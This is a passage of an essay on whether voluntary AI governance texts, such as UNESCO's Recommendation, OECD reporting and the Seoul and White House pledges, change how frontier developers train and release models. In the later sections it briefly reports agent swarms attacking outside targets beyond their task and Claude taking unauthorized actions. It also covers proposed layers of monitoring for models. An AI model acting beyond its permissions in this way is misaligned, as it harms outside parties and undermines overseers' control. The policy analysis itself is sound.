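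Anthropic's approach is reasonably defensible because readers can learn more from a detailed policy than from a fresh summary, and a company that answers many questionnaires would otherwise have to keep a dozen versions consistent. But the company can rewrite the page behind the link. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the part of the hub that the report cites most often, now mentions compliance with California's SB 53, which became law months after Anthropic filed its first report. A reader who follows the link today doesn't see what the company was telling the OECD in April 2025, so the report is a poor record of whether Anthropic's practices have changed.

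### What the first round achieved

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. They found the answers mostly general and hard to verify. Companies often didn't distinguish what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but seldom gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well the tests worked. A third of the reports relied heavily on links.

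The framework's designers are partly to blame. Many questions took the form "does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without revealing much. Some companies didn't know whether to write about a particular model or the whole firm, so 13 described company-wide practice, 10 mixed the two, and one wrote mainly about specific models. A customer choosing between two developers could hardly compare such reports.

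The people who wrote the reports were more positive. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 participants, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025). Some had mainly reorganised public information, while others had to collect new material from inside the company. Many said this work had improved coordination between departments, although several Japanese companies found it difficult. The OECD makes a similar claim and adds that some companies report benefits in dealing with clients and investors.

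This is believable, because a company that has to write down who handles reports of dangerous behaviour may discover that nobody does. The effect would be real even if no outsider read the report. But the evidence is testimony from companies that chose to take part. A developer that already has a safety team and a published framework also has less to discover than a telecoms company writing its first AI policy. No interview is known to have produced an example of a developer changing a test or a release because of the questionnaire.

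Researchers and companies disagree about whether companies' reports should be compared. When Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of reports, some objected strongly, and the researchers concluded that crude scores could drive companies away. They would prefer to give companies credit for being open and handle audits separately. Bogen and colleagues want more structured questions, some figures, and a statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. They argue that a company with good practices gains little from reporting if readers can't tell it apart from one with bad practices. Both concerns are sound, because harsh comparisons can drive the worst performers out of a voluntary scheme, while the best performers may leave if there is no comparison at all.

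For the second version, the OECD simplified the form, gave model developers different questions from companies that only use models, and added material on AI agents. It still does not check the answers. It plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, but does not appear to have published the results. Sixteen organisations have now reported twice, and the analysis would be most useful if it compared their new answers with their earlier ones.

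Even a visible improvement might be due to EU law rather than shared principles. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment on the OECD's analysis of 20 first-round reports, Hersey (2025) noted how much companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. A developer preparing documents for European regulators could reuse them for the OECD.

### A survey of 2,972 companies

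The AI Company Data Initiative is closer to UNESCO's text. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO launched it in 2024 with a voluntary survey based on the AI Recommendation, covering subjects such as human oversight, data, workers and the environment. Their first report, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), relies largely on documents that companies had already published rather than on survey responses.

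Researchers gathered annual reports, AI policies, privacy policies and similar material for each company. A language model filled in the survey from these documents. It was instructed to enter an answer only where the evidence was explicit, and to put anything that needed interpretation in a separate field. Analysts spot-checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, and the researchers invited companies to correct or add to their entries.

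This method can cover 2,972 companies, but it probably undercounts good practice. A company that assesses its AI systems without disclosing it looks the same as one that does nothing. A sentence such as "our approach reflects international ethical standards" would need interpretation, so it shouldn't count as following a framework. The entries are also only spot-checked, so no human reads most of them.

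The main results were:

- 43.7 per cent of companies publicly state that they have an AI strategy or guidelines.
- 13 per cent say they follow a formal framework for governing AI.
- Of that 13 per cent, 53 per cent name the EU's AI Act.
- 72 per cent do not report any impact assessment for AI.

The last figure is relevant to UNESCO's text because ethical impact assessment is the first of its policy areas. Other explanations also fit the assessments that companies do report better than UNESCO's text does. The most common kind, at 18 per cent, concerns data protection, where EU law already required assessments. Fewer than one company in ten reports assessing effects on human rights.

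Companies report having oversight committees more often than they report specific controls. Forty per cent say that their board or a committee oversees AI, but only 12.4 per cent report a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7 per cent report a formal register of their AI models. A board can't oversee much if it doesn't know which models the company uses. Some of the other companies almost certainly keep a register privately, though, since they have little reason to publish one.

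### How many companies name the AI Recommendation

UNESCO's announcement of the report put the share of companies following a framework at one in ten. The difference from 13 per cent is probably rounding, since the report describes the 87 per cent that do not claim to follow a framework as "nearly 9 in 10". The report also prints 28.7 per cent beside the same sentence, but that must be a mistake. It would leave only about seven companies in ten without a framework, and it doesn't fit the low figures the report gives for most industries.

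Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO list UNESCO's AI Recommendation among the frameworks a company could name, but don't report how many companies named it. Of the 2,972 companies in the sample, 13 per cent, or about 386, follow a framework. Among those companies, the most cited frameworks after the EU's AI Act were the US standards institute's voluntary risk framework, at 12 per cent, and the standards of two international bodies, ISO and IEC, at 10 per cent. At most 10 per cent therefore named the Recommendation, which is about 39 companies, or 1.3 per cent of the sample.

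That is a low number five years after UNESCO's members adopted the text, and it comes from a survey that UNESCO helped to design. A shortage of citations doesn't prove that a text had little influence, but far more companies, about 205, named the AI Act, and nearly half of them operate outside the EU. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO use this to argue for mandatory reporting, because companies seem much more likely to follow a framework backed by law. "Follow" may be too strong, since a company can say that it adheres to the Act merely because it has to obey it, but that would still support their point that companies respond to law.

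Most companies in the sample use AI rather than build frontier models. Information technology companies make up only 12 per cent of it, about as many as industrial firms and slightly more than mining and chemicals companies. The researchers also chose companies partly by stock market value, so the sample probably excludes privately held developers. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI or Anthropic behaves. It is better evidence about whether their customers are likely to ask hard questions, and a customer without its own impact assessment probably won't demand one from its supplier.

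In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk, and a person checked every classification. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users don't want. Almost no company of any kind mentioned the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety.

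These developers are among the few companies that could do anything about misalignment. They may be working on it without saying so in the documents that Saeri and colleagues collected, and the sample left out several leading developers because they were not publicly traded. Still, one would expect this pattern when companies choose what to disclose. Discrimination is a familiar subject, and companies can point to established policies on it, but a company that admits its next model might be hard to control has to explain why it is building it.

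### When investors use what companies disclose

A pension fund can ask a company why it publishes less than its competitors and vote against the directors if it dislikes the answer. Ten investors with $1.2 trillion under management support the AI Company Data Initiative for this reason, and they can nominate companies for the researchers to cover.

A larger group has been doing similar work since September 2022. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), the group began with 32 investors who pressed 44 technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI. Nineteen of the companies did so within a year and a half. By November 2025 the group had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion.

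The timing is consistent with the investors having an effect, but OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the investors started, and many technology companies would have published something about AI in 2023 without any encouragement. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which convenes the group, describes the link as a correlation. A few companies acknowledged that the investors had enabled or hastened their decision to publish. These acknowledgements are better evidence than the overall count, though companies have reason to flatter their shareholders.

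The investors then asked for more than principles, including details of who oversees AI and how companies assess its effects on human rights. Progress has been slower. Of the 76 companies the group approached, 52 responded in some way, but the largest American cloud companies have mostly avoided dialogue. Several of these companies build frontier models or supply the computing power for them. A company that is growing quickly and has plenty of willing shareholders can ignore a letter with little risk, even one from investors with trillions of dollars.

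Climate reporting offers better evidence that disclosure can change conduct. Saeri and colleagues cite research by Downar and others on a British rule that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions every year. Companies under the rule cut their emissions by roughly 8 per cent relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe, which is stronger evidence than a fall in British emissions alone would be. The rule required companies only to report, so the cuts apparently came from the publicity or from the work of measuring emissions.

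That rule required British companies to report even unflattering figures, and to report them in tonnes of gas, which an investor could compare from one year to the next. AI developers don't have to report, and there is no equivalent unit for the danger of an AI model. The OECD could still ask for a few numbers, such as how many days outside testers had with each model before release, how many serious problems they found, and how many releases the company delayed as a result. An auditor could check these against the company's records. Some developers would probably refuse to answer, and under a voluntary framework the OECD could do little except publish which questions they left blank.

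## What frontier developers cite, promise and do

Besides answering questionnaires, frontier developers publish safety frameworks, conduct documents and system cards. A conduct document, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models or OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how a model should behave, and the company uses it in training. In a system card, the company reports the tests it ran on one model before release. If UNESCO or the OECD had influenced decisions about training and release, these documents should show some trace of it.

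### Which outside texts the documents draw on

No frontier developer's safety framework appears to cite the AI Recommendation or the OECD AI Principles as the source of a rule. The outside sources are mostly technical or are the company's own earlier promises. Anthropic loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Google DeepMind uses a scale from the research organisation RAND to grade how well it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Meta and Microsoft linked their frameworks to commitments they had made around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. System cards mainly report results against the thresholds in the company's own framework, so they add few other sources.

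The best example of soft law influencing how a model is trained is Anthropic's use of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948 with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. In May 2023 Anthropic published the principles it was using to train Claude, several of which it had taken from the declaration. During training, a model compared two possible answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, for instance the one that did more to support freedom and equality. Anthropic then trained Claude to prefer answers like the chosen ones.

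Anthropic drew on the declaration without any ministry following up or any parliament passing a law. Some employees wanted a widely accepted statement of values, and the declaration was available. Its effect on Claude may have been small, because Anthropic also drew on Apple's terms of service and a rival laboratory's rules. Nobody has published a measurement of how Claude would have behaved without the declaration. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the company's reasoning in its own words.

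Citations are a poor measure of influence, so it helps to ask what a company would have done differently without the text it cites. Google DeepMind would have needed another security scale, and Meta might not have published a framework in February 2025.

### The pledge to UNESCO

UNESCO once asked companies directly to accept its AI Recommendation. In February 2024, at UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Kranj, Slovenia, eight organisations promised to "integrate the values and principles" of the Recommendation when designing and deploying AI. UN News' *World News in Brief* lists them as Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce, Telefónica, the mobile operators' association GSMA, and INNIT. Microsoft is the only leading frontier developer among them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign.

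UNESCO's press release, *AI Ethics*, claims that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their full role in guaranteeing human rights. "Compels" is too strong for a letter of commitment with no penalty. MITSMR Middle East's *Eight Global Tech Companies Commit to Ethical AI in Collaboration with UNESCO* repeats the verb and adds that companies must carry out due diligence. The companies also accepted that testing before release is essential, which brings the pledge close to the rule governments had added to the AI Recommendation in 2021.

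Microsoft and Telefónica went on to chair a business council on AI ethics that UNESCO set up with companies in Latin America, so the pledge led to further meetings. However, there seems to be no published review of whether any of the eight changed how it builds or tests AI. UNESCO could start one fairly easily by asking each signatory to name one product that it altered, delayed or cancelled because of the pledge.

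The leading developers have been more willing to sign promises written for them.

| Developer | First safety framework | UNESCO pledge, 2024 | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (Google signed) | May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
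| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | No | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| DeepSeek | None known | No | No | No | No | No |

### The White House commitments and how well companies kept them

The White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023, and nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws before release (red-teaming), protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

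*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on these promises. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worded from the original text, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had kept the promise, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

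The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple, which had joined a year after the others, scored 13.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a US government institute test their models. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, but companies that make no such models got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

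A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, and a company has good reason not to explain how it guards its weights. The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

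These scores measure compliance and are weak evidence of whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined that September averaged 45. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already a better fit for the early signatories' business. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which a company selling models would do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after making such a promise and explain what they did differently because of it.

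Two of the 16 companies, Microsoft and Salesforce, had also signed the UNESCO pledge. Microsoft scored lower than three companies that had not signed it, and Salesforce, at 50 per cent, scored slightly below average. The scores are weak evidence about the UNESCO pledge because the study measured a different promise, but they do not suggest that its signatories did better than the other companies.

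President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments. These now overlap with a two-page White House accord that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. The companies also agreed that their models should not break into other people's systems, after three of them disclosed incidents of roughly that kind.

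Trump called the accord morally binding, and supporters of UNESCO's recommendations claim about the same for them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, an auditor who reports to a board committee could leave a written record, which would be an improvement on 2023, when no one set up a way to monitor the promises. It is too early to know which companies have appointed such an auditor.

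### Seoul and the dates of the safety frameworks

In May 2024, around the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In these frameworks, they were to set out the point at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Four more companies signed later.

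The leading developers published their first frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's came out in September 2023, OpenAI's that December, and Google DeepMind's on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies announced their Seoul commitments. Those commitments can't have caused these three frameworks, though Google may have timed its publication for the summit. The White House commitments of July 2023 preceded all three, but did not include the frameworks' distinctive feature, thresholds of dangerous capability that trigger stronger safeguards. That idea came largely from Anthropic and the testing group now called METR.

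The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments influenced the companies that followed more than the AI Recommendation did. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in early February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. Four companies with different businesses are unlikely to have picked the same fortnight by chance. The Seoul promise was voluntary, but it set a deadline and specified a document to publish, and it probably changed what these companies published, or at least when. The AI Recommendation had been available to them for more than three years, but it neither set a deadline nor specified a document.

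Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored those 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate or said clearly what would make them halt development, although they had promised at Seoul to do something close to both.

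Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, reasoning that if it stopped alone, less careful rivals would continue without it. The reasoning is respectable, but the change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording, and the Seoul commitments included no procedure for complaining about it.

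Campaigners have nonetheless used these promises. Google released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a full safety report only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Like the Soviet dissidents, they could quote a promise back to the party that had made it. Google's critics cannot do this with the AI Recommendation, because it contains no promise by Google.

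The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but seems not to have published a safety framework by the end of 2025. DeepSeek did not sign them, though it and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024. Binding Chinese rules, in force since August 2023, require both companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Those rules are a more likely reason for them to test a model than anything agreed in Paris or Seoul.

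### What binding law added

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

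The largest developers already published frameworks and model reports, so these laws required little new of them. Downs and colleagues would expect companies to comply well with such laws, but would not take that as evidence that the laws had changed what companies do. But SB 53 does change what happens when a company fails to keep its word. Google received an embarrassing letter after publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. A large developer that did the same with a frontier model today would probably be breaking California law.

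In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disagreed and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Whoever was right, OpenAI had to defend its reading of a document that it could have interpreted as it liked a year earlier. One risk is that lawyers will respond by making frameworks vaguer.

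In December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the law. Anthropic could then keep revising its older voluntary policy without each ambition in it becoming a legal duty. It is easy to trace the law's effect on the company's documents, but much harder to see whether Anthropic also changed its testing.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies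 to it.

The penalties also differ greatly. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised 81,000 times that amount, $81 billion, when it listed its shares in November 2026. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission has only been able to use this power since August 2026, so fines have had little time to affect behaviour.

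### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

A developer gives up much less by publishing a framework than by holding back a model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. The delay is to last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic will extend it if safety has not improved enough by then, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

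Amodei gave two main reasons for the delay in a paragraph that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and to reduce the risk of misalignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company had decided to hold itself to a higher standard. In that paragraph, he did not attribute the standard to a law or an international text.

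The background suggests causes within the AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) had described two worries. The first was that AI was speeding up its own development, possibly beyond what people could understand and control. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

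Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes an earlier pause, during which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. OpenAI had paused first, in August. Amodei may be right that no new incident caused the November delay, but the summer's incidents could still explain why Anthropic raised its standard.

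METR had also reported in early November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Many of the company's employees and some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for developers to coordinate on their pace. These recent and specific pressures leave very little for UNESCO's text to explain.

Outsiders have questioned whether Anthropic gave up anything by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might just have finished pretraining one group of models and be using its computers for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's training schedule could settle the question. The company committed in September to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Amodei (2026) writes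 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has begun working with them.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind, although share prices move for many reasons. Karpf (2026) had already objected to industry self-regulation in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. A leader can pause more easily than a company in third place. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

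Amodei agrees that voluntary action is not enough. The November essay proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Anthropic now waits 14 days on its own before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, but according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He probably supports a longer wait by law because it would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

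### Whether an ethics code changes engineers' choices

Even if executives never mention international principles, those principles might still influence the people who write the software. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on a similar document, the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society.

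The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was built on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short dilemmas, most of them based on real questions from a programmers' forum, and either chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

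The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. In one, a developer could take confidential data home to keep working or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code (10 per cent) would have taken the data home, as would six of the 56 who did not see it (11 per cent).

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If half of developers would choose some action without the code, an experiment with groups of about 50 has a good chance of detecting a change only if the code moves that share by roughly 27 percentage points. On a question about collecting users' data, 28 per cent of students with the code chose the first option, against 44 per cent without it. That gap could be chance or a real effect that the study could not confirm. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics,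 so the experiment tested what a written code adds to such a message. Participants were also reporting what they would do, under no pressure from a manager or deadline.

McNamara and colleagues adapted their experiment from a 1998 study of business students, which also found no significant effect. Several other studies outside software have found that people make fewer unethical choices when they have a code of ethics, so the wider evidence is mixed. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2018 experiment or run one with staff at a frontier developer.

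More encouragingly, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, said they would write such software in a similar dilemma. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, but engineers may well learn more from a memorable case than from a list of principles. A company could test this cheaply by giving some new staff the list and others a detailed account of the swarm attack.

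### The case for slow influence

The best argument for the AI Recommendation is that its influence is too slow and indirect to show up in citations or a short experiment. Students may learn its principles in an ethics course and later ask about human oversight in a company meeting without remembering where they learned the term. Anthropic's use of the 1948 declaration shows that an old text of this kind can become useful for a purpose its drafters did not foresee.

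Hiring could add to this. In the November essay, Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that almost every time, those companies became much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is plausible because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will get them the job, which would mislead other companies about its importance. The evidence is also one chief executive's account of their own company. For UNESCO to benefit, good researchers would have to turn down jobs over something in its text, and there is no known case of that.

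Influence through law is more promising. Legislators have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system. In the preamble to the AI Act, EU legislators also recalled seven non-binding principles that an expert group published in 2019. The Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it promotes codes of practice, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks.

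On the safety of the most powerful models, though, ideas have mostly passed from developers to governments. Anthropic and METR developed capability thresholds, governments and companies adopted them at Seoul, and European and Californian rule-makers then built on them. UNESCO's principles are more likely to influence companies on subjects such as discrimination, privacy and explaining decisions, where the principles are more detailed and companies have less of a head start. They could affect decisions about training or release only if somebody turned the rule on testing into a technical standard, with methods and pass marks. A large developer in California would then at least have to explain how it had dealt with that standard.
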